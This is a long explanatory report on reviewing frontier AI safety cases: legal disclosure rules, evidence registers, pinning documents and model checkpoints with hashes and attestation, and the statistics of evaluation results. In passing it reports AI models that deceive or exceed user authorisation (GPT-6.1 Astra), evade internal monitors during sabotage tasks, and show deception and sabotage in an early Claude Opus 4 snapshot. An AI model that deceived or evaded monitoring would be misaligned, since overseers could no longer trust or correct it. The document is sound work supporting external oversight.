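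Public disclosure is an advantage, but California requires much less in the document. For example, the developer of Model M could write that an outside firm spent three weeks testing the model for biological risk. If Firm H's test was part of the developer's own risk assessment, the developer would also have to summarise the result. It wouldn't have to name Firm H, link to its report or state which checkpoint the firm tested. Giving a model to an evaluator doesn't count as releasing it, so the evaluator may well have tested an earlier version, and the reader might not know.

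The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban could be more useful to a reviewer than the disclosure rule. If the developer of Model M published its first draft, which overstated Firm H's findings, it would be taking a legal risk as well as making a bad argument. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable at the time and made in good faith. A developer could presumably show this more easily if it had kept the report and a note of who read it.

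Developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. If the developer publishes part of Firm H's report with two paragraphs blacked out, it must keep those paragraphs. But this rule doesn't require it to keep the report if it publishes only one vague sentence about outside testing, because it hasn't redacted anything.

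Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The public can't get these summaries through a records request. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations, but nobody has to check a transparency report before the developer publishes it.

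### Other American measures

A safety case can cite the wrong version of a law, just as it can cite an old evaluation report. An earlier text of New York's RAISE Act would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for other people to repeat them. This would have been very useful to reviewers, and SB 53 has nothing like it. But New York has since amended the act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, so a developer or reviewer should rely on this duty only after finding it in the final text.

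The annual independent audits in Illinois's SB 315 start in 2028. They would give someone outside the company the job of checking, which SB 53 doesn't do. The scope of each audit would determine whether the auditor checks the outside evaluation reports themselves, so a safety case that cites an audit should state what the audit covered.

In its 2025 form, California's SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors. A register would help a reviewer find out who an auditor is, but a registered auditor can still write a report that doesn't support the claim being reviewed.

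The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary. A developer could mention it in a safety case as a promise, but would need another document to show that it had kept the promise.

### Company policies

SB 53 gives some company policies legal force. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which must describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons. So if the developer of Model M promised in this framework to attach every outside report, it would have to keep that promise until it publicly changed the text. A promise in a blog post or a separate policy may not have the same force.

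OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May and kept its older Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks. In the newer document, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators, whereas a signatory to the EU Code must use outside evaluators unless one of two exceptions applies. The Code is therefore the place to check whether an outside report on an OpenAI model must exist.

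OpenAI's rule on updates is also looser than the Code's. Under the Code, a developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, its tendencies and the tools and other resources available to it haven't changed. OpenAI's rule mentions only capabilities, and lets the company skip the update if they haven't *materially* changed. But a model can become more dangerous without becoming more capable. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, recounts that OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond what the user had authorised. OpenAI also promises an update if it has reasonable grounds to think its case for acceptable risk has been materially undermined, which would probably cover a change that serious. A smaller change in a model's tendencies might not trigger an update under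 either of OpenAI's rules.

The framework could also cause confusion about names. OpenAI records its results in a "Safety and Security Model Report", which it treats as the same thing as California's transparency report. The EU version goes to the AI Office with almost no redactions, while the California version is public and can leave out a lot. A citation to "the Model Report" should specify which version.

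Anthropic's policy, described in the first section, provides for stronger review than the EU Code does. The evaluators required by the Code test the model, but Anthropic's external reviewers read the company's argument, so they could catch the misuse of an outside report.

Google DeepMind comes closest to requiring a safety case before release. When it published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, it said it reviews a safety case before an external launch if a model has reached a relevant capability threshold. The review is internal, so outsiders may never see the case or the reports it cites.

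In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

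Some of the guidelines would help a reviewer of any safety case. OpenAI recommends keeping transcripts of its models' actions in write-once storage, which makes it much harder for anyone, including a model, to alter them later. If evaluators' transcripts were stored the same way, a reviewer could compare a summary with what happened. thezvi lists recorded dissents, approvals by senior leaders and audits among the other recommendations. He thinks fully implementing them would hugely improve on current practice but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

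Seven weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use and then to public release. The company's statement that it writes safety cases is only evidence that they exist. To audit one, a reviewer would need the case itself and the documents it cites.

### What must exist, be attached and be checked

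The EU Code and SB 53 both require the developer to write its own report. The Code usually also requires an outside evaluation, but it doesn't clearly require the evaluator to write a report. SB 53 requires neither an outside evaluation nor an outside report.

The Code requires the developer to attach or link to outside reports, but only in the version for the AI Office. Under SB 53, the developer only has to describe the outside evaluators' involvement.

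Neither the Code nor California's law requires anyone outside the company to compare the developer's claims with the outside reports before release. The AI Office can ask questions, and California's attorney general can go to court, but neither has to act. The Code requires developers to make somebody responsible for assurance about their risk processes, with outside help "as appropriate". That person could check the citations but doesn't have to. Anthropic's external reviews are closer to what a reader would want, but they depend on the company's own policy.

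The table uses the five criteria from the previous section to score what the two legal regimes and OpenAI's framework each require a developer to do about an outside report. A careful developer could do better than any of them requires.

| | EU Code (AI Office's copy) | SB 53 (public report) | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes, for signatories | Yes | Yes, as company policy |
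| Identified | Partly: report attached or linked, but no page or passage | No: only the extent of outside involvement | No |
| Fixed | Partly: updates to the Model Report have versions, but linked reports may not | No | No |
| Obtainable | Mostly: confidentiality terms can keep a report out | No: the public gets a summary | No: the public gets details of OpenAI's own assessment |
| Sufficient | Partly: results, methods and samples, but no check that the outside report supports the claim | Partly: a summary that must not be materially misleading | Partly: a written justification and the conditions under which it might fail |
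| Answered for | Partly: executives are responsible for risk, but nobody has to record having read the report | Partly: the company is liable for misleading statements | Partly: OpenAI names the companies responsible for compliance, but no reader of the report |

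## Tracing each claim to a fixed document and a fixed model

Neither the EU Code nor SB 53 requires a developer to say which page of an outside report supports which claim, so a reviewer usually has to start by working out what the case claims, which document supports each claim, and which model version that document describes. Most of this takes patience more than expertise, and a reviewer can do it before anyone judges whether the tests were good.

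### Breaking the case into claims

Safety engineers have two standard ways to lay out an argument, and both are useful even if the developer wrote its case as ordinary prose. The simpler one, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), uses the three parts introduced in the first section. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object.

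The true-or-false condition rules out some claims that sound factual, such as "Outside experts tested Model M extensively", because nobody has said how much testing is extensive. "Firm H's specialists got usable help on 2 of 20 planning tasks" meets the condition, and a reviewer can look it up.

Broken down this way, the biological part of the Model M case contains at least five claims:

1. Amateurs who try to make a biological weapon fail at certain known steps.
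2. Model M doesn't give usable help with those steps.
3. Firm H's specialists tried harder to get help than a real amateur would.
4. Firm H tested the same model that the developer is releasing.
5. The developer suspends accounts that repeatedly ask for dangerous material.

A developer would probably write down the first three claims, because they make up the main argument. The other two are easy to leave out because they have nothing to do with biology, but the case doesn't work without them. For example, if claim 4 is false, Firm H's report is about a different model from the one the case covers.

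Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the 1990s, puts the same content in a diagram. Claims are rectangles called goals, and evidence appears in circles called solutions. A parallelogram called a strategy shows how several smaller goals together support a larger one. GSN also has separate symbols for context and assumptions, which is useful for claim 5, which Firm H assumed but didn't test. Neither notation makes a reference more precise, so a circle labelled "Firm H's report" is as vague as a footnote with the same words.

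Large safety cases often consist of modules by different authors. In GSN, one module can borrow a claim from another through an "away goal", a box that states the claim and names the module that argues for it. Suppose the biosecurity team borrows claim 5 from the safeguards team, which has shown it only for customers who log in with the developer's own accounts. The biosecurity module has to state that assumption along with the claim, because the claim doesn't cover customers who all reach Model M through a reseller's single shared account.

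Modules can also rely on each other in a circle. The biosecurity module's case that the remaining risk is small might rest on the filters catching most misuse, while the safeguards module's case that the filters are good enough rests on the model being unable to help much with weapons. Each module looks complete on its own, but an auditor can catch the circle by tracing every borrowed claim back to evidence.

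### Building the evidence register

The evidence register is a table of every document the case cites, with the version, the passage, the model tested and the claim it supports. If the developer hasn't supplied one, the reviewer should build it. The three entries below for Model M cover Firm H's report, a cyber trial by an invented Institute K and one of the developer's own tests.

| Field | E1 | E2 | E3 |
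|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Specialists got usable help on 2 of 20 planning tasks | Model M can't complete a simulated attack on a company network | The developer suspends accounts after repeated dangerous requests |
| Document | Firm H, *Red-Team Assessment of Model M*, report 17 | Institute K, *Cyber Range Trial* | Developer, *Account Suspension Test* |
| Version and date | 1.2, 3 May | Draft, 12 April | 2.0, 28 April |
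| Passage | Section 4, pages 14–19; caveat on page 30 | Page 8, second table | Section 2, pages 3–5 |
| Copy and hash | On file, 7c41… | Web link only | On file, b09e… |
| Tested | M-31, safeguards on | M-27, safeguards off, no web browser | M-31, suspension system 5 |
| Released | M-31, safeguards on | M-31, safeguards on, web browser | M-31, suspension system 5 |
| Evaluator's access | Three weeks, test account | Five days, test account | Full access |
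| Who can read it | Regulator, and reviewers under a confidentiality agreement | Anyone | Regulator, and reviewers under a confidentiality agreement |
| Open questions | None about which document or model | Is there a final report? Does the result hold for M-31 with a browser? | Do resellers suspend accounts too? |

E2 may turn out to be good evidence, but the reviewer can already see that Institute K tested an older checkpoint without a tool that the public will have, and that the only copy of its draft is on somebody else's website. In a safety case written as prose, those facts might be forty pages apart or missing.

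The access field matters because outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The register should record all three where the report gives them.

Reviewers have already made tables like this for published documents. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares how developers tested their models, and cites the system card page for an entry on which version a developer tested. It also uses separate labels for "No tests reported" and "None mentioned". Separate labels are worth copying because a blank cell could mean that there was no test, that the developer left out a detail of the test, or that the reviewer forgot to look.

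Once the register exists, the reviewer can use it to find claims with no entry, which are unsupported, and documents that support no claim. Such a document is either padding or, more worryingly, something the developer read and decided not to discuss.

Lee and colleagues also sort evidence into seven families, including empirical results and expert judgement. Noting the family in the register is useful because a reviewer may be able to rerun a test but can only question an expert. Lee and colleagues envisage software that updates the case after each round of testing. This would keep the register current, but it could also replace the evidence for a claim without anyone rereading the argument. An automatic update should therefore reopen the affected entry for review.

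### Fixing the document

The reviewer should take the version number and date from the document itself, since file names and web pages are often wrong. This matters even for documents a few weeks apart, as METR's separate reviews of two versions of one Anthropic report show. Page numbers are the best way to locate a claim in a PDF. Some system cards are web pages without page numbers, so the reviewer should save a PDF copy and cite both the page and the section heading, in case another reader has only the website.

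A web link alone is a poor way to identify a fixed version of a document. In a 2014 study of legal writing, Zittrain, Albert and Lessig found that more than 70% of the links in the Harvard law journals they checked, and half of those in US Supreme Court opinions, no longer led to the material cited. The Pew Research Center reported in 2024 that 38% of the web pages it sampled from 2013 were gone a decade later. Pew counted only pages that had disappeared, whereas the legal study also counted pages whose content had changed. Changed content is the worse problem for a reviewer because the link still appears to work.

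Neither study looked at AI safety documents, most of which are less than ten years old. But the EU Code requires signatories to keep descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years, so the links supporting those descriptions may need to work for that long too.

ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company web pages, recorded OpenAI's safety page on 19 August and again on 5 September. The earlier version listed 14 system cards, addenda and technical reports. The later one listed 10, followed by a "Load more" button, and the card for o3 and o4-mini was among the four no longer visible. The documents were probably still behind the button, and ConductAtlas rated the change as low in severity. But a safety case that referred readers to "the system cards listed on OpenAI's safety page" would have pointed to a different list within three weeks.

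The remedy is to keep a copy of each document. For public documents, an outside archive is better than the developer's server because the developer can't edit the archived copy. The reviewer should open that copy to check that it is complete, since archives can miss content that appears only after a click. A confidential annex can't go into a public archive, so someone has to hold it under agreed terms, and the register should list the holder.

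Readers can check that they have the same copy of a document by comparing its cryptographic hash, a short string, often 64 letters and digits, calculated from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same string. ConductAtlas prints a hash for each version of a page. The hash for OpenAI's safety page begins e3ad32c8 in August and d0074104 in September, which shows that something changed but not what or how much.

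So if Firm H publishes the hash of its report, and a reviewer's copy gives the same hash, the reviewer has exactly the file that Firm H had. This works for secret documents too. Firm H could publish the hash of a confidential annex on the day it finished, and a regulator who received the annex a year later could check that nobody had edited it. (A very short annex needs some random text added first. Otherwise, an outsider could hash "pass" and "fail" and see which one matched.)

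A matching hash shows only that two files are identical. It doesn't show that the report is true or complete, or that anyone has read it. It also doesn't show who wrote the report, which requires a digital signature, or when, which requires a dated record that the author can't alter. If the developer supplies both the file and the hash, it could have changed the file and then calculated a new hash, so the reviewer should get the hash from the evaluator. Saving a PDF again can change its hash without changing a word, so if the hashes don't match, the reviewer should compare the texts before accusing anyone of tampering.

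### Fixing the model

A fixed report can still describe a different model from the one released to the public. The reviewer should compare the checkpoint, safeguards, tools and test software in the report with those in the release.

A model's name isn't enough to identify a checkpoint. Lee and colleagues note that many AI products depend on models that another company maintains and can update without notice. An evaluator who tests "Model M" through a public service in April and again in May may have tested two different models. The best record is a hash of the weights from the day of the test. If the evaluator never had the weights, the developer has to supply it. A dated checkpoint name is the least a reviewer should accept.

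Differences in safeguards between the tested and released versions of a model can make evidence stronger or weaker. Future of Life Institute recorded tests on a "helpful-only" model, one without the usual safety measures. If that version can't do something dangerous, the released version probably can't either, as long as the two are otherwise alike. But the test doesn't show whether the safeguards work. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever the released model uses tools, so an outside test without that monitoring would have covered a less protected system. The reviewer shouldn't assume that the monitoring offsets any risks found in the test, because OpenAI also reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

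Tools usually make a model more capable, so a test with fewer tools is weak evidence that the released model is harmless. AISI suggests testing again after significant changes such as web search, links to other software, fine-tuning for a particular field or a longer context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once). It adds that other people's work can also increase risk, for example when an outside group releases better software for running models as agents. A report can therefore go out of date even if the developer changes nothing.

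The test software includes the prompts, the scoring and the number of attempts. The Future of Life Institute found that one developer reported "pass@12" for cyber challenges and often "pass@1" for self-improvement tests. Under pass@12, the model gets credit if any of 12 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts scores 10% under pass@1 and about 72% under pass@12 (1 − 0.9¹²), so the two scores can't be compared without conversion. The register should also record the hardware and software versions, because small rounding differences can change a model's next word and then everything after it. With those conditions fixed, engineers can often reproduce a model's outputs exactly.

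Mismatches are hard to avoid because outside tests take weeks and developers keep training in the meantime. In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for deception and sabotage and advised Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic disclosed this in its system card and attributed the behaviour at least partly to the snapshot's excessive obedience to system prompts, the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation starts. Anthropic also said it was confident that later snapshots had much less of the problem.

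This was unusually candid, and the explanation may well be right. But Apollo's work is evidence about the early snapshot, and Anthropic's confidence in the later ones rested on its own assessment. A glaring fault can also hide subtler ones, because testers spend their time on it and may blame it for other odd behavior. A safety case that cited Apollo's testing as an outside check on the released model would overstate what that testing covered.

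With GPT-5.5, the difference was in the final safeguards, which only OpenAI's own red-teamers had tested properly. According to Transformer, they confirmed that these safeguards blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. That is useful, but it covers only jailbreaks that somebody had already found. AISI might have found new ones, so the reviewer should record OpenAI's result as evidence about known attacks.

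A developer can also release a setting that it never tested. In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI said it hadn't rerun its safety evaluations on gpt-5-thinking-pro, which is gpt-5-thinking with extra computation running in parallel, because it judged the existing results to be "strong proxies". The weights were the same, so this argument is stronger than it would be after further training. But the extra computation is meant to improve answers, possibly including dangerous ones. If gpt-5-thinking had only just stayed below a danger threshold, its results would be weak evidence that gpt-5-thinking-pro also stayed below it.

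The *Scope of testing* section of OpenAI's 2024 card for o1 has a better format for this kind of disclosure. It names the two checkpoints it covers and describes the later changes as incremental improvements in following formats and instructions, with the same base model. It concludes that the earlier results on frontier risks still apply. Many readers were still puzzled that o1 often scored worse than its preview version. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by thezvi, quotes an OpenAI employee's explanation that the company hadn't run some of the benchmarks on the release version. A reviewer should ask for the checkpoint names, the reason earlier results should still apply, and evidence for that reason.

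The best evidence is usually a bridging test, in which someone reruns part of the old test on the released model. The rerun needs many attempts, and a developer learns very little from rerunning five prompts and seeing nothing new. Suppose that M-27 gave usable help in 10% of attempts and the developer wants to rule out that M-31 does so in 20%. The tester needs about 200 attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that doubling at the usual 5% significance level. That is ten attempts per task if there are 20 tasks, and probably more in practice because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

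### Proving which model ran which test

Everything so far depends on someone honestly reporting which checkpoint was tested. Two technologies can replace part of that trust with an attestation, which here means a signed record or a mathematical proof linking a result to particular files.

The first is trusted hardware. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area that even the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for testing models this way:

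1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. The enclave starts up from published software and creates a fresh encryption key. The hardware signs a statement of which software is running and which key it made, and both the developer and the auditor check the signature.
3. The developer encrypts the model with that key and uploads it. The auditor does the same with the test, so neither sees the other's files.
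4. The enclave calculates hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and then runs the test.
5. It publishes a single overall result in a public log, with a signed statement that links the result to those hashes.

Later, another enclave can serve the model to users. It checks the model's hash against the log, stops if they don't match, and can attach a signed statement to each reply. This would settle claim 4 in the Model M case and also catch honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong checkpoint.

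The prototype was slow because its enclaves had no GPU. It ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 at 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. It also cost about 48 times as much, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens against $0.12. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares GPUs with ordinary processors and excludes the enclave's additional overhead. To fit the model in the enclave, the team had to quantise it, which means storing its weights less precisely. The quantised version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the more precise version. The enclave can certify that one version came from the other, but not that they behave alike, so the reviewer would still have to compare the two models.

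Newer hardware has removed most of the slowdown. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models on Nvidia's B200 chips with and without the protected mode. The protection reduced throughput by about 1–3% with careful configuration, but by 30–40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. They ran all their tests on one machine with eight GPUs, so a model spread over several machines might slow down more. They also didn't measure how long attestation takes or test whether the protection works.

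Schnabl and colleagues require everyone to trust the hardware maker. *PAL*M* (2026), a related system for attesting to properties of large models, also depends on trust in the Intel and Nvidia hardware and excludes physical attacks, such as tapping the connection to the memory. But security researchers have since used cheap attacks of that kind to extract the secret keys that sign attestations, and to run GPU programs outside the protected area while still passing Nvidia's checks. This is a problem for safety cases because the developer whose claim the attestation is meant to check may own the machines. The test should therefore run on hardware in someone else's building.

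The second technology is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it, which here are the model's weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the developer first converts the model into a long list of equations that a correct run must satisfy. This step also produces one key for making proofs and another for checking them. The developer then runs the test as usual and, for each answer, makes a proof that the answer came from weights with a published hash. It can bundle these proofs or combine them into one proof of the overall score. Anyone can check the result without seeing the weights. A user who later doubts a reply can challenge the developer to prove that it came from weights with the same hash.

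This method doesn't rely on special hardware staying secure, but it requires a lot of computation. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds to prove one step of a language model with only 250,000 parameters, and each new token needs its own proof. Newer methods require far less computation.

| System | Model tested | Measured cost | Hides the weights from the person checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
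| Enclave without a GPU (Schnabl and colleagues) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | About 48 times the price of a GPU | Yes, if the hardware is secure |
| Protected GPUs (Asad and Grunseid) | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | About 1.5% of throughput on four GPUs | Yes, if the hardware is secure |
| zkLLM, a zero-knowledge proof | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388 seconds to prove one inference, 2.4 to check it | Yes |
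| Sable, a proof without zero knowledge | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds per 4,096 tokens on one GPU | No |
| FlashProve, a zero-knowledge proof | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | About 1 second per 111 tokens on one GPU | Yes |

The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which proposes a check that takes much less computation. The developer commits to a record of the whole calculation, then reveals only the numbers along a path through it. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes about 12 milliseconds. The check examines only a sample of the calculation, so it gives less certainty than a full proof, and it also reveals some of the weights.

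The last two rows come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). Solberg works for MoonMath.ai, which built Sable, and describes Anthropic's FlashProve as a rival. At Sable's price of 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens, proving 200 attempts of that length would cost about $13 and take one GPU a little over five hours. Both are small compared with three weeks of specialists' time. But Sable is meant for models whose weights are already public, because about 19,000 proofs would reveal a model's weights. Each proof is at least 106 MiB.

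FlashProve hides the weights, but by default it proves only one token, the model's top choice after a given passage. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. Solberg adds that FlashProve would still accept a reply after someone had cut it short. In a safety test, the missing part could contain dangerous content.

Sable and FlashProve also prove a slightly different model from the usual one. Ordinary models use rounded decimal arithmetic, which is awkward to prove, so both systems replace it with whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 agrees with the original's top choice of token at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version differs from the original at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. A developer could serve the whole-number version to the public, and the proof would then cover the released model. If the developer serves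 the original instead, the reviewer still needs a bridging test, because the proof covers only a closely related model.

Neither technology shows that the test was good. South and colleagues write that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If the scoring code marks a dangerous answer as harmless, the hardware will still sign the wrong score. In the scheme of Schnabl and colleagues, the reviewer would see only the overall result and couldn't find the mistake by reading transcripts. A proof of what Model M replied to Firm H also wouldn't show that Firm H had asked the right questions.

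A developer could also run an attested test ten times and cite the best result. All ten attestations would be genuine. To catch this, the public log would have to record each run when it starts, before anyone knows the score.

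## Checking that the cited report supports the claim

A reviewer who has found the right passage about the right model can set it beside the claim and compare them point by point. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did this in part of its assessment of GLM-5.2. It quoted the claim by the developer, Z.ai, that GLM-5.2 was "the strongest open-source model" on standard coding benchmarks, and put its own results and a comment alongside. In the comment, CAISI defined which skills it counts as "coding" and agreed that the model was probably the strongest with public weights. Without that definition, CAISI and Z.ai could have disagreed only because they meant different things by "coding".

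### Comparing a claim with its source

Suppose Model M's system card contains the sentence "Model M cannot find the errors in a faulty laboratory protocol" and cites page 12 of a report by Firm J, another invented evaluator. On that page, Firm J writes that the model failed in all 50 independent attempts, each on a protocol picked at random from a large set.

| | Card | Page 12 of Firm J's report | Gap |
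|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | "A faulty laboratory protocol" | Protocols for growing bacteria | Nobody tested other kinds |
| Threshold | "Cannot find the errors" | A success meant finding every error | The model may have found most of them |
| Elicitation | Not stated | One prompt, no web search | A user could try harder |
| Sample size | Not stated | 50 attempts | The reader of the card can't see it |
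| Uncertainty | None: "cannot" | Not stated, but the reader can calculate it | The success rate could be several per cent |
| Qualifications | None | "Longer attempts might do better" | Lost in the summary |

The passage supports a narrower claim: "In 50 attempts at bacterial protocols, with one prompt and no web search, Model M never found every error." The developer may have good reasons for making a broader claim, but it would have to state them.

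Qualifications often disappear when someone shortens a text. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audited 12,668 academic papers that tested AI systems. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem before answering, and it can change their scores a lot. Among papers that tested such models, 21.2% disclosed in the full text whether the mode was on, but only 2.2% did so in the abstract. Of all the abstracts, 52.5% also made claims about a whole class of AI systems. Anyone who summarises a long report in a few lines has the same problem, though the percentages come from academic papers and may not carry over to system cards.

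Firm J's scoring rule may matter more than its result. A model that found four out of five errors each time would fail every attempt but could still help an amateur a lot. The reviewer should also ask when the developer chose the threshold. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format for language models in high-stakes work, calls for setting minimum scores before any results arrive, so that nobody can pick a threshold to fit them. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't do this in their own example. Their system averaged 0.92, but it would have failed on two dimensions if the minimum for each had been 0.80.

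Developers can also change the evidence they use for a conclusion when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model had roughly reached the benchmark thresholds below which the company could simply rule out ASL-4, a higher tier in its safety policy, on AI research ability. Anthropic ruled it out anyway, mainly on qualitative impressions of the model and a survey of employees. That may have been the right decision, but a safety case that cited the benchmark scores for this conclusion would be citing evidence that Anthropic no longer mainly relied on.

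The reviewer should record a verdict on each claim, with more options than "true" and "false". *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (2026), an audit of one company's AI system, uses six labels: verified, supported, preliminary, hypothesis, not established and rejected. The card's sentence about Model M would get "not established". That label doesn't mean that the model can find the errors. The narrower version would get "supported". The audit also distinguishes checking a calculation from repeating the experiment behind it, and a reviewer who has only recalculated Firm J's percentages should say so.

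### What 50 failures can show

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. That chance is about 61% for a model that succeeds 1% of the time, so Firm J would probably have seen no successes from such a model. It is about 0.5% for a model that succeeds 10% of the time.

The exact one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which 50 straight failures would happen 5% of the time:

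(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

The true rate could be zero, but Firm J's result can't rule out, at the usual standard of confidence, that Model M succeeds about once in 17 attempts. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of this upper limit, which is 6% here.

Whether 5.8% is low enough depends on how the model might do harm. If a single attempt is expensive or likely to attract attention, that rate may be reassuring. If a user can try 100 times for a few dollars and recognise a good answer, a model with a 5.8% success rate would have a 99.75% chance of succeeding at least once. Firm J would need 299 attempts without a success to bring the upper bound below 1%, and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%.

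A reader can't do any of this if the card gives the result as "0%" and leaves out that there were 50 attempts. The same "0%" could come from 5 attempts, for which the upper bound is about 45%.

The number of attempts can also overstate the amount of evidence. If Firm J had used only five protocols and tried each one ten times, the attempts at each protocol might have mostly succeeded or failed together. In the worst case, the 50 attempts would be worth no more than five, and the bound would be 45% again. The same would happen if the model had refused to answer 45 times, because a refusal shows little about what the model can do. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, noted in one pre-release report that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35–90% of some of its question sets, and it corrected for refusals when comparing the models.

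For Firm H's 2 successes in 20 tasks, the corresponding upper bound is about 28%, if the tasks are a fair sample of the planning an amateur would need help with. That is nearly three times the observed rate of 10%, so a developer who quotes the 10% should probably quote the upper bound too.

These bounds apply only to the test conditions. A better prompt or access to a web browser could change *p* itself, and even 10,000 more attempts with the old prompt wouldn't show that.

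### What a checkable report contains

A reviewer can only make these comparisons if the evaluator or developer has written down enough detail. The most specific checklist for this is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities and has 28 criteria in six groups:

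- **Threat relevance:** which danger the test relates to, which results would rule it in or out, and an example question with an answer.
- **Construction and scoring:** the number of questions, their type, and who or what graded the answers.
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and how the testers tried to get the best performance.
- **Performance:** typical and best scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions.
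- **Baseline:** how human experts did on the same test, or a reason for using another comparison.
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what would have changed it, how long staff had to think about the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

If some details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and including a statement from that body in the report. They grade only the reporting, so a pointless test with thorough documentation could score very well. The first version leaves out red-teaming, so it doesn't formally apply to Firm H's report, though most of its questions would be worth asking there.

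Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro reports. For most tests, two of them scored each criterion separately, then the group settled disagreements. They invited the companies to object before they finished. Several criteria are alternatives, so they counted 23. Each of 16 criteria was at least partly met for at least one test in at least one report, but the totals for single tests were much lower. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The highest total for any one test was 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report and 5 of 19 in Google DeepMind's.

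None of the three companies met the other seven criteria for any test. They gave no example questions, didn't fully describe their elicitation, and didn't say concretely what evidence would have changed their conclusions. For instance, Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons without showing one, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

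The case of o3 shows how an accurate citation can mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find all the correct answers, and there o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A claim that o3 was no better than o1 at virology would have matched OpenAI's figures exactly and probably been wrong. (SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI hadn't ignored it.)

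Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that the model outscored them on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On one of the tests, however, the experts had taken a harder version than the model did, so those scores are not directly comparable.

These results describe three reports from spring 2025, and Reed and colleagues thought that reporting was becoming more detailed. No newer scoring against STREAM appears to be public. Future of Life Institute's somewhat later *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records what developers disclosed. For one set of cyber tests, for example, it lists 23 private challenges, simulated networks of 25–50 machines, and the tools the model could use. It doesn't grade these disclosures against STREAM's criteria, so it can't show whether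 the scores have improved.

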